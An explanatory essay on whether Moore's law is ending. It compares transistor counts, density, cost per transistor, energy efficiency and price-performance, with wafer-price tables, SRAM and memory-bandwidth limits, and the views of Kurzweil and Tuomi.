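# Moore's Law and the Future of Computing Growth: Exponential, Slowing or Linear

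## Moore's law and the other measures of computing growth

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an engineer who published the first version in 1965 and later co-founded the chip maker Intel, and it has described the semiconductor industry fairly well for most of the time since. Whether it has ended depends on the measure, because the name now covers several quantities that once improved together and no longer do. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing rapidly around 2004, while energy efficiency kept improving more slowly and the number of transistors per chip kept growing. So one person can say that the law ended twenty years ago and another that it still holds, and both can be reading their data correctly. The choice of measure matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, many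 of which assume some rate at which computation becomes cheaper or more plentiful.

### Transistors, chips and nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type used in modern chips, current can flow through a short channel of silicon between two contacts, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate lowers an energy barrier in the channel and lets current through. Without that voltage, almost no current flows. A few transistors wired together make a logic circuit, which computes something simple, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". A processor consists of enormous numbers of these circuits.

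A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that contains transistors and the wires that connect them. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round silicon wafer, using light to project the circuit patterns onto it (lithography), and then cut the wafer into separate chips. Some chips don't work because of defects, and the share that do is called the yield.

A node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, such as "90 nm" or "2 nm", where a nanometre is a billionth of a metre. In *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, James describes how each new node in the early decades cut the length and width of the features a factory could print by about 30 per cent. A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide takes up 0.49 of the area, so each node doubled the number that fit in a given space. Node names once referred to a physical length but no longer do, so a "2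 nm" transistor may have no part that measures two nanometres.

### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore's law was originally a claim about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that doubling the number of components on a simple circuit nearly halves the cost of each one, because they share the same piece of silicon and the same package. Past some point, adding components lowers the yield enough to raise the cost per component. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per circuit minimizes the cost of each. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to manufacture as in 1965. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he extended that trend to project 65,000 components in 1975.

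Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origins of the law. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that the first point was a single transistor and that he had not expected much precision. Sixteen annual doublings from one component give 65,536. He had wanted to persuade sceptical customers that integrated circuits had a future.

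The most complex chips kept close to that line for the whole decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could last. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had increased the density of components about 32-fold. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but the total increase was about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to designers' cleverness in reducing the area wasted on isolation and wiring. Little of that waste was left to remove. In the memory chip he plotted for 1975, the working parts already lay side by side, and he thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. Growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, and he suggested that complexity would be doubling every two years by the end of the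 decade.

Moore's own factors imply a slightly faster pace, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore noticed in 1995 that the industry had followed this steeper line and had switched to the new pace at once, without the five-year delay he had allowed for. Koomey (2011), an energy researcher, gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years for transistors per chip between 1971 and 2006. The 18-month figure that popular accounts attribute to Moore comes from David House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about chip performance rather than the number of transistors.

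### Dennard scaling and why clock speeds stalled

More transistors would have been of limited use if each had used as much power as before. Moore noted in his 1965 article that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rules, which engineers call Dennard scaling, in a 1974 paper. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints that paper.

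If a manufacturer divides a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per node, the transistor's area falls by κ², so about twice as many fit in the same space. Capacitance, the charge a component stores per volt, falls by κ, because the area shrinks by κ² while the insulator gets thinner by κ. The current also falls by κ. The time a circuit needs to switch is the charge it must move divided by the current. This time falls by κ, so the chip's clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by κ³, or a factor of about 2.7.

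Power per unit area is the product of four of these things: circuits per unit area, capacitance, clock frequency and voltage squared. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) writes it as κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1. Twice the transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, give off no more heat per square millimetre than before. If the voltage stays where it was, the last term drops out of the product:

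| Change per node, with κ = 1.4 | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Capacitance per circuit | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1.0 |
| Power per unit area | × 1.0 | × 2.0 |

From the mid-1990s, manufacturers cut supply voltages roughly as the scheme required. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives the working rule as ten volts per micrometre of feature size, or 1.3 volts at the 130 nm node. The rule would give 0.2 volts at 20 nm, but it reaches a thermodynamic limit there.

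Every transistor has a threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it turns on, which corresponds to the height of its energy barrier. A few electrons in warm silicon have far more energy than the average, and their number falls off exponentially on a scale of kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of the electron. This scale is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and making the transistor smaller does not change it. Some electrons therefore always get over the barrier of a switched-off transistor. According to the National Research Council, this leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was not a concern. At 300 millivolts, by the same rule, it is 100,000 times greater in each of many millions of transistors.

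The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between them. Slides from the National Research Council (2011) put the lowest workable threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts and the supply at no less than three times that, which implies a floor of 0.6 to 0.9 volts. Chips were close to that floor by 2005. Dennard wrote in 2006 that leakage had become significant at the 90 nm node, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Horowitz and colleagues date the slowdown in voltage reduction to 130 nm, one node earlier. They add that designers deliberately accept some leakage, since a chip uses the least power overall when leakage is about 30 per cent of switching power.

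The voltage floor only partly explains the trend in clock speeds. Designers had been raising clock speeds much faster than Dennard's rules allowed by dividing a processor's work into ever shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 delays of a standard test circuit at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003 and 2004. Power density in microprocessors rose about 30-fold in the process. Adjusted for better transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its i486 and drew 23 times the power. Chips were nearing 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove, when falling voltages stopped offsetting the increase. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years before that growth stalled around 2004. Manufacturers then began putting several simpler processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work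 among them.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt if each did not use less power. This seems right for the decades before 2005, but it is too strong as a claim about every decade because, as James recounts, new materials and transistor shapes carried Moore's law into the 2020s without Dennard scaling. After Dennard scaling ended, chips could no longer get faster without using more power per unit area. Even at a constant clock speed, power per unit area rises by 40 per cent at each node in the table's fixed-voltage case, so designers have to leave parts of the chip idle or save power elsewhere.

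### Five quantities that share one name

The popular form of Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which a manufacturer can raise simply by making a bigger chip. Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, does not depend on chip size. The two measures can grow at very different rates. On Moore's figures for 1959 to 1975, components per chip rose about 65,000-fold, while density rose only about 3,200-fold.

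Cost per transistor is the cost of making a square millimetre of chip divided by the number of transistors on it. Of the five measures, it is the closest to what Moore wrote about in 1965. James reports that it fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year during the early nodes, which means it halved every two to three years. Higher density does not guarantee cheaper transistors. If a new node doubled both the density and the cost per square millimetre, the cost per transistor would stay the same, and the law of 1965 would fail while the law of 1975 still held. Much of the argument over recent nodes is about whether cost per transistor still falls as density rises.

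The rising cost of factories is one reason to worry about Moore's law. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Moore recalled in 1995 that a typical piece of production equipment cost $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected it to cost $12 million within a couple of years. New factories were then beginning to cost more than $2 billion. A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if its output of transistors grows faster than its cost, as it easily did when the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. The harder problem is raising the money to build the factory before it sells any chips.

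Computations per joule is a measure of energy efficiency that can be traced back to before the chip. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, started with the vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s and found a fitted doubling time of 1.57 years over more than six decades. This trend is called Koomey's law. In Electronic Design in 2016, Naffziger and Koomey reported that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which they attributed to the same physics that had stalled clock speeds. Using doubling times rounded to 1.5 and 2.5 years, they calculated that the gain over ten years had fallen from 100-fold to 16-fold; the unrounded values give about 83-fold and 14-fold. Either way, efficiency now improves roughly a sixth as much in a decade as it used to.

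These figures are for computers at full load. In ordinary use, most computers are idle most of the time, so better power management can save a lot of energy, though it does little for a computer that always runs at full load. Naffziger and Koomey found that between 2009 and 2016, the efficiency of servers doubled every 2.9 years at full load and every 1.7 years in typical use.

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. For AI it is usually measured in FLOP per second per dollar, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Price-performance equals the number of transistors a dollar buys times the speed obtained from each transistor. It can therefore keep rising after transistors stop getting cheaper if designers get more arithmetic out of each one, which is the purpose of chips specialised for AI. According to the National Research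 Council, people who talk about scaling computers usually mean performance per dollar. The council also notes that power use affects this measure, because a hotter chip needs a more expensive power supply and cooling.

### Exponential, linear and S-curve growth

Moore joked in 1995 that his law had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. The vertical axis of such a plot is logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10, for example, is the same height as the step from 10 to 100.

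Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year. If N₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after t years is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T). On a logarithmic plot this is a straight line, and a longer doubling time makes the line less steep but still straight. Growth under Koomey's law, for example, has been slower since 2000 but is still exponential. People who speak of a "slowdown" do not always say whether they mean a less steep line or one that curves.

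Linear growth adds a constant amount a each year: N(t) = N₀ + a × t. The percentage growth rate falls as the total rises, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. On a logarithmic plot, the curve climbs quickly at first, then keeps flattening but never becomes level.

An S-curve has a ceiling K. The standard version is the logistic function, N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)), where T is the doubling time at the start, far below the ceiling. Its logarithmic plot is very nearly a straight line at first, then bends and levels off at K. Three quantities that all start at 1 and double in the first two years show how far the paths diverge:

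| Year | Exponential | Linear | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 6 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 11 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 16 | 970 |

Linear growth visibly diverges from exponential growth within a few years, but an S-curve can take longer. Its growth rate is the initial rate times (1 − N/K), where N is the current quantity and K is the ceiling, so a quantity that has reached one per cent of its ceiling is still growing at 99 per cent of its original rate. After ten years the S-curve in the table is 3 per cent below the exponential, and real data on chips scatter by more than that. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million hardly changes the ten-year values. Early data therefore fit a wide range of ceilings, or no ceiling, about equally well.

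Horowitz and colleagues remark that "no exponential can last forever", which is true but does not help predict when growth will slow. Predicting a limit in advance requires evidence beyond the growth trend itself. Moore found such evidence twice. In 1975 he looked at the layout of a memory chip and saw how little empty space remained. Twenty years later he compared the industry's sales with the output of the world economy. Sales had been about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986 and, on trend, would reach 1 per cent around 2005, 10 per cent around 2025 and 100 per cent by the middle of the century. Revenue had to level off while the cost of factories kept rising, so he concluded that money would eventually determine the pace of progress.

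There are four main views about what comes next. Some hold that transistor scaling is ending because each further shrink costs more and brings less improvement. Others expect exponential growth to continue through specialised chips and new ways of combining them, rather than through smaller transistors. A third view is that the growth of computing for AI now depends on rapidly rising spending and will slow when spending rises more slowly. Finally, some argue that technology improves linearly, by roughly constant amounts rather than the constant percentages most forecasters assume.

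## The case that transistor scaling is ending

Most people who say Moore's law is over mean that a new node no longer makes transistors much cheaper, or that density now grows more slowly than it used to. Few of them think that transistors have stopped shrinking. The case is mainly economic, and it relies on wafer prices that chip makers do not publish.

### Huang, Gelsinger and Hutcheson

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip designer Nvidia, has declared Moore's law dead many times since 2017, according to TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*. The best-known occasion was in September 2022, when he was defending the price of a new graphics card. Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch* quotes him as saying that the ability to deliver twice the performance at the same cost, or the same performance at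 half the cost, every year and a half was "completely over". He blamed the price of wafers. TechPowerUp (2022) objected that Huang was talking about cost and not about shrinking, but Moore was also talking about cost in 1965. A better reason for caution is that Huang had an expensive product to sell.

Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said at MIT in March 2023 that the doubling time was now "closer to every three years". Over a decade, that means a 10-fold increase, compared with 32-fold if the count doubles every two years. The growth is still exponential, and Gelsinger did not expect the slower pace to last. Brown's *Intel CEO* reports that he thought Intel could go from chips of about 100 billion transistors to a trillion by the end of the decade. To do that, Intel would have to double the count roughly every two years. If it doubled every three years, it would reach only about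 500 billion by 2030.

G. Dan Hutcheson is an analyst at TechInsights, a consultancy that takes chips apart and models what they cost to make. He describes himself as a champion of Moore's law for more than 40 years, but he gave up that position in October 2025. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) argues that the cost of a given area of wafer is rising faster than transistor density because manufacturing has become more complex. He thinks chip makers will keep shrinking transistors to make chips more valuable, but no longer to make them cheaper.

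In an earlier, undated note in *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson argues that with inflation of 4 per cent a year, or 8.2 per cent over two years, the cost per transistor must rise if density grows by only 7 per cent in that time. This is right in current dollars, in which the cost rises by about 1 per cent. But if wafer costs rise only at the rate of general inflation, the transistor becomes 6.5 per cent cheaper in real terms. The argument therefore depends on his further point that growing complexity pushes wafer costs up faster than general inflation.

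### How slowly density now grows

TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, had its 5 nm node (N5) in high-volume production by early 2020. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put the density gain from N5 to N3E, the main version of 3 nm, at 1.3 times for a typical mixed chip. TSMC's research page *Logic* gives a gain of more than 1.15 times over 3 nm for the next node, N2, with mass production planned for the second half of 2025. The two gains multiply to about 1.5 times in five and a half years, which is a doubling time of more than nine years.

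That is much slower than Gelsinger's three years. Part of the difference is that he was describing the number of transistors per chip, which can grow faster than density if manufacturers stack silicon or join several pieces in one package. Pure logic circuits have also shrunk more than whole chips have.

The announced steps after N2 are smaller. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists a gain of 1.07 to 1.10 times for A16, the 1.6 nm-class node, over an improved version of N2. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC has moved volume production of A16 from 2026 to 2027. In its April 2026 announcement, TSMC (2026) promised that A13, due in 2029, would take up 6 per cent less area than A14, due in 2028, and that N2U, a late version of the 2 nm node, would offer 2 to 3 per cent more logic density. A13 and N2U are refinements of existing nodes, so their gains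 are weak evidence of how large the jump to A14 will be.

### From wafer price to cost per transistor

The cost of one working transistor is

c = W / (D × A × Y),

where W is the price of the wafer, D the number of transistors per square millimetre, A the area of the wafer that holds complete chips, and Y the yield. If A and Y stay the same, the change in c from one node to the next is the ratio of the wafer prices divided by the ratio of the densities. With a density gain of 15 per cent, the wafer price can rise by only 15 per cent before transistors become dearer.

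Estimates of the price increase from 3 nm to 2 nm wafers vary widely, largely because reports disagree about the 3 nm price. Most put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of a 66 per cent increase. Scotten Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, put the 3 nm price below $20,000, which makes the increase more than 50 per cent. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) puts the average 3 nm price at $25,000 to $27,000, which makes the increase only 10 to 20 per cent.

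Jones, who also works for TechInsights, made the calculation because he doubted the $30,000 figure. Before 3 nm production began, customers had told his firm that wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000, but TechInsights later worked out from TSMC's accounts that the volume price was thousands of dollars below $20,000. He expected 2 nm wafers to cost less than rumoured too, at least for large customers, who pay much less than small ones. TechNode's report came eight months later, and the price of 3 nm wafers may have risen in the meantime, since TSMC now raises its prices every year, according to TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026).

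Patel and Ahmad estimate that the previous step, from 5 nm to 3 nm, raised wafer costs by about 35 per cent. Density rose by 56 per cent in the best case and about 30 per cent in most designs. They judge even the best case to be the weakest improvement in cost for any major node in more than 50 years. The table applies the formula to both steps.

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
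|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm, best case | +35% | +56% | −13% |
| 5 nm to 3 nm, most designs | +35% | +30% | +4% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, from $25,000–27,000 to $30,000 | +11% to +20% | +15% | −3% to +4% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, from $20,000 to $30,000 | +50% | +15% | +30% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, highest estimate | +66% | +15% | +44% |

None of these rows shows anything like the 20 to 30 per cent annual fall of the early nodes, so there is good evidence that cost per transistor has roughly stopped falling. A steep rise is less well supported, because it depends on pairing the highest price for a 2 nm wafer with a low price for a 3 nm one.

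The wafer price also includes TSMC's profit, so it can rise faster than the cost of manufacturing. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that a 2 nm factory making 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $9,300 per wafer for 2 nm and $6,700 for 3 nm. The difference would explain only about a quarter of a $10,000 price increase. Materials and extra processing steps explain some of the rest, and profit may explain a good deal of it. Customers have to pay that profit too, but margins can shrink if competitors catch up, and Jones thought a price of $30,000 would push customers towards Intel and Samsung.

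### Did the fall in cost end at 28 nm?

Many accounts date the break much earlier. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk, citing IBS, gave the usual account that cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has since risen to $2.16 at 3 nm.

The last figure must be the price of a large batch of transistors, most likely a billion. If it were the price of one, a chip with 50 billion transistors would cost more than $100 billion. In *Economics in the 3D Era*, Scotten Jones (2020) projected a density of 266 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 3 nm node. At that density, a standard 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, would hold about 19 trillion transistors. If the wafer costs $20,000, a billion transistors cost $1.06 and 100 million cost only 11 cents. Defective chips, wasted edges and less dense designs could easily double these costs.

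The claim about 28 nm began as a forecast. Zvi Or-Bach (2012), in *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?*, based it on an IBS chart from about 2011, before TSMC had launched its 20 nm node. Or-Bach ran a company that promoted stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking. By 2015 IBS itself was more hopeful about the 10 nm node. Its head, Handel Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, wrote that the cost of a gate, a basic logic circuit, no longer followed the pattern he had projected for 20 nm and 16/14 nm. Intel was still showing a chart on which cost per transistor fell faster than before at 14 and 10 nm, as Or-Bach noted with some puzzlement in *Intel -- The Litmus Test* (2015). IBS has made large revisions to related estimates, too. Its figure for designing a 16/14 nm chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018, according to Semiconductor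 Engineering's *What will that chip cost?*

Later evidence does support a break of some kind. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that cost per transistor had been flat since 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. IC Insights figures reproduced in EEJournal (2018) show the price of a same-sized wafer slightly more than doubling between 28 nm and the nodes from 20 nm down. *Cost of transistors*, a set of notes on computer hardware, gives a plausible cause. Flat transistors leaked too much current below 28 nm, so manufacturers had to build three-dimensional ones, which took more and more processing steps.

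But it is less clear whether costs have been flat ever since. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University modelled the price of one large chip at several nodes. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives prices of $331 at 16/12 nm, $274 at 10 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Dividing each wafer price by the chip price gives 12, 22, 40 and 71 chips per wafer, so the chip evidently gets smaller from node to node while keeping the same number of transistors. On these figures, the cost per transistor fell by 30 per cent between 16/12 nm and 7 nm, then levelled off. Scotten Jones has disputed the model's capital costs on SemiWiki, an industry website, because he found that they differ more from his own as the nodes get smaller.

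Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of density figure. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* lists wafer prices of $6,000 at 10 nm, $10,000 at 7 nm, $16,000 at 5 nm and $18,000 to $20,000 at 3 nm. Combined with Jones's densities from 2020, these prices imply that the cost of a billion transistors fell slowly but steadily, from $1.54 to $1.39, $1.22 and about $1.01. Those densities are for tightly packed logic, however. TSMC advertised an 84 per cent gain in logic density at 5 nm, but Patel and Ahmad say the real gain was closer to 52 per cent. With that figure, a transistor became about 5 per cent more expensive between 7 nm and 5 nm, rather than 12 per cent cheaper as Jones's densities imply.

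### The claim that transistors are now getting dearer

In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (April 2026), Ben Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies goes further than Shah, arguing that cost per transistor stayed roughly flat through N3E and began rising at N2. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. His reasons are that factories cost nearly twice as much for the same output, that less of the older equipment can be reused because the new transistors need different machines, and that very large chips lose a lot of output to defects.

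Bajarin's estimate at N5 is about four times what the wafer price and Jones's logic density would give. Big AI chips waste more silicon and pack transistors less tightly, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake, but it means his dollar amounts aren't comparable with those of IBS. Bajarin puts more weight on the direction of the curve than on its level.

The size of the increase is harder to reconcile with the other figures. TSMC's density gains from N5 to A16 multiply to about 1.6. At the same yield, cost per transistor would double only if wafers became 3.3 times as expensive, or more than $50,000 each, which is far above any reported 2 nm price. The low end of his range, around $8, requires a wafer price of about $40,000. So either A16 wafers will be much more expensive than N2 wafers, or his model assumes a lower yield. Outsiders can't easily check which is true, because the model is proprietary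 and A16 has yet to reach volume production.

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they are about to use in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same silicon as the logic circuits. Each bit occupies a cell of six transistors. TSMC's smallest cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm to 0.021 at 5 nm. At N3E it was still 0.021. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 0.021 for N2 as well, from a paper TSMC presented in February 2025. (Tom's Hardware had earlier reported 0.0175.)

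N2 does fit about 10 per cent more memory into each square millimetre, but the gain comes from the circuits around the cells. The new transistors have a higher ratio of "on" current to "off" current, so TSMC can attach 512 cells to one shared wire, where the limit used to be 256. The chip then needs fewer circuits to read and write the cells.

SRAM scaling has stalled partly because the method that shrank logic cells doesn't work on SRAM cells. From 16 nm to 3 nm, the channels in TSMC's transistors were upright silicon fins, often several per transistor. Designers made logic cells smaller by removing fins, but TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* explains that they can't do this with SRAM cells. An SRAM cell also has to keep its bit when the processor reads it but change easily when the processor writes to it. Weakening the transistors that connect the cell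 to the rest of the chip makes reading safer but writing harder, so designers have less freedom to shrink individual transistors.

Patel and Ahmad's typical chip is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog circuits, which also shrink slowly. If only the logic shrinks, doubling its density cuts the chip's area by a quarter. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, the chip would still be half its original size. Designers can partly get around this by putting memory on a separate, cheaper piece of silicon.

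### Arithmetic has outrun memory bandwidth

Most of an AI model's data doesn't fit in SRAM, so it sits in separate memory chips called DRAM. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between these chips and the processor. Asterisk reports that peak bandwidth grew about 30-fold in 20 years, while peak arithmetic speed grew 90,000-fold. Bandwidth therefore doubled about every four years and arithmetic speed about every 1.2 years. A processor that could once fetch a new number for each calculation must now reuse each number many times or wait for data.

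The gap may be smaller. The same essay says elsewhere that the arithmetic speed of graphics processors doubles about every two years, which would be only 1,000-fold in 20 years. Even then, bandwidth would have fallen behind by a factor of more than 30.

Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each one. Clock speeds have barely risen since 2004, so most of the improvement has to come from more connections. Manufacturers now stack DRAM in layers beside the processor to make room for them. Asterisk put the price of the most advanced stacked memory at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary DRAM, and noted that heat might rule out stacks of more than 12 layers.

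Asterisk concluded that computation for the largest models can grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if developers let the time spent moving data no more than double. The calculation holds only if total memory bandwidth grows no faster than the bandwidth of a single memory system. But every AI chip comes with its own memory, so a company that buys ten times as many chips also gets ten times the bandwidth, though the chips then have to exchange more data with each other. The memory gap therefore seems to be better evidence that individual chips run below their advertised speed than that AI computing will soon stop growing.

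### TSMC's decision to wait on high-NA EUV

Most of the cost evidence comes from consultancies' models, but TSMC's choices are evidence too. Manufacturers print the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The newest EUV machines have a higher numerical aperture (NA), meaning their optics collect light from a wider range of angles and so resolve finer detail. A high-NA machine can print in one exposure some patterns that would otherwise take two or more, but it costs around $400 million, roughly twice as much as an ordinary EUV machine.

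TSMC has bought high-NA EUV machines for research but doesn't use them in mass production. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the main reason was cost, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026). None of the nodes TSMC has announced through 2029 is expected to need the machines. In 2025, Kevin Zhang, a senior executive, said the company could move from 2 nm to A14 without high-NA while keeping the number of processing steps about the same (van Gerven, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*, 2025).

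TSMC made a similar choice at 3 nm. The first version of that node used about 25 EUV layers and cost more than most customers would pay. TSMC gave up some density to reduce the count to 19 in a later version, N3E. In both cases, the company with the most at stake chose cheaper manufacturing over the finest features it could print, which fits the view that cost now sets the pace of scaling.

TSMC's decision to wait before using high-NA lithography machines is limited evidence that transistors are about to stop shrinking. TSMC can wait partly because its engineers keep getting more out of the older machines, and Intel plans to use high-NA for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028. In 2022, Mark Papermaster, the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD, expected transistors to keep improving for another six to eight years but to cost more (TechPowerUp, *AMD Still Believes in Moore's Law, Unlike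 NVIDIA*).

### A dearer transistor can do more work

A transistor that costs more can still be a better buy if it is faster or uses less power. TSMC says N2 runs 15 per cent faster than 3 nm at the same power, or uses 30 per cent less power at the same speed. If a transistor costs 30 per cent more and switches 15 per cent faster, a dollar buys about 12 per cent less switching than before. With TechNode's wafer prices, a dollar buys 10 to 19 per cent more, so whether the extra speed makes up for the extra cost depends on the wafer price.

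Lower power use strengthens the case for new nodes, because AI chips run for years at high load and their owners pay for the electricity and cooling. CSET's *AI Chips* concludes that leading-edge chips are more cost-effective for AI than older generations. How much efficiency each node adds is less certain. SemiWiki repeats a TSMC claim that energy-efficient computing improved more than 140-fold from 28 nm to N2. Jones multiplied the power savings TSMC had announced for each node over the same span and got less than 9-fold. The larger number presumably includes improvements in chip design.

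Design matters even more for the price of computation. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reports that Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. The price rose 6-fold, but the newer chip did at least 17 times as much computation, so a dollar bought at least 2.8 times as much. TSMC's logic density rose only about 5-fold between the nodes Nvidia used for those two chips. Much of the gain must have come from designing the chips specifically for AI.

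## The case that exponential growth will continue by other means

People who expect computing to keep growing exponentially mostly accept that transistors are getting harder to shrink. They argue that price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, matters more than transistor density, and that it has kept growing exponentially through several changes of technology. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made the historical version of this argument famous. Engineers argue more specifically, listing ways to get more computation out of silicon without much smaller transistors.

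### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how much computing speed $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers. The plot starts with the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms. He argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve and that another takes over when it levels off, so overall growth remains exponential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and saw three-dimensional circuits as the obvious next step.

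Kurzweil attributes this growth to feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and success attracts more money. Critics often reply that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits do when they reach a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that technology relies on better tools and human ingenuity, which don't run out in the same way. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but says computing won't approach it this century.

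This argument extrapolates from four successful changes of technology. They are some evidence that a fifth will come, but the feedback argument doesn't explain why a successor should be ready when the old technology stalls. The general claim has held up fairly well since 2001, because price-performance kept rising after clock speeds stalled. But the growth came largely from flat chips specialised for parallel arithmetic, rather than from the carbon nanotubes and three-dimensional logic that Kurzweil had in mind. His law is also hard to disprove, because almost any new source of growth can count as the next paradigm.

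### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

A year later the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that the trend was too loosely defined to count as a law. Moore had written about the number of components on the cheapest chip. By the 1990s people were applying his law to the computing power available at a fixed price, and they often supported one version of the law with data for another. Tuomi also doubted that Moore's projection of 65,000 components for 1975 had come true. As confirmation, Moore had cited a memory chip that held 16,384 bits, which Intel soon stopped making.

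Transistor counts didn't grow steadily either. On Intel's microprocessors, the count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. If the count had doubled every 18 months from 1971, a processor in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million in Intel's Pentium 4. Assuming a two-year doubling instead gives an error of only about 10 million, so the two-year law fits much better than Tuomi's verdict that it "never was valid" suggests.

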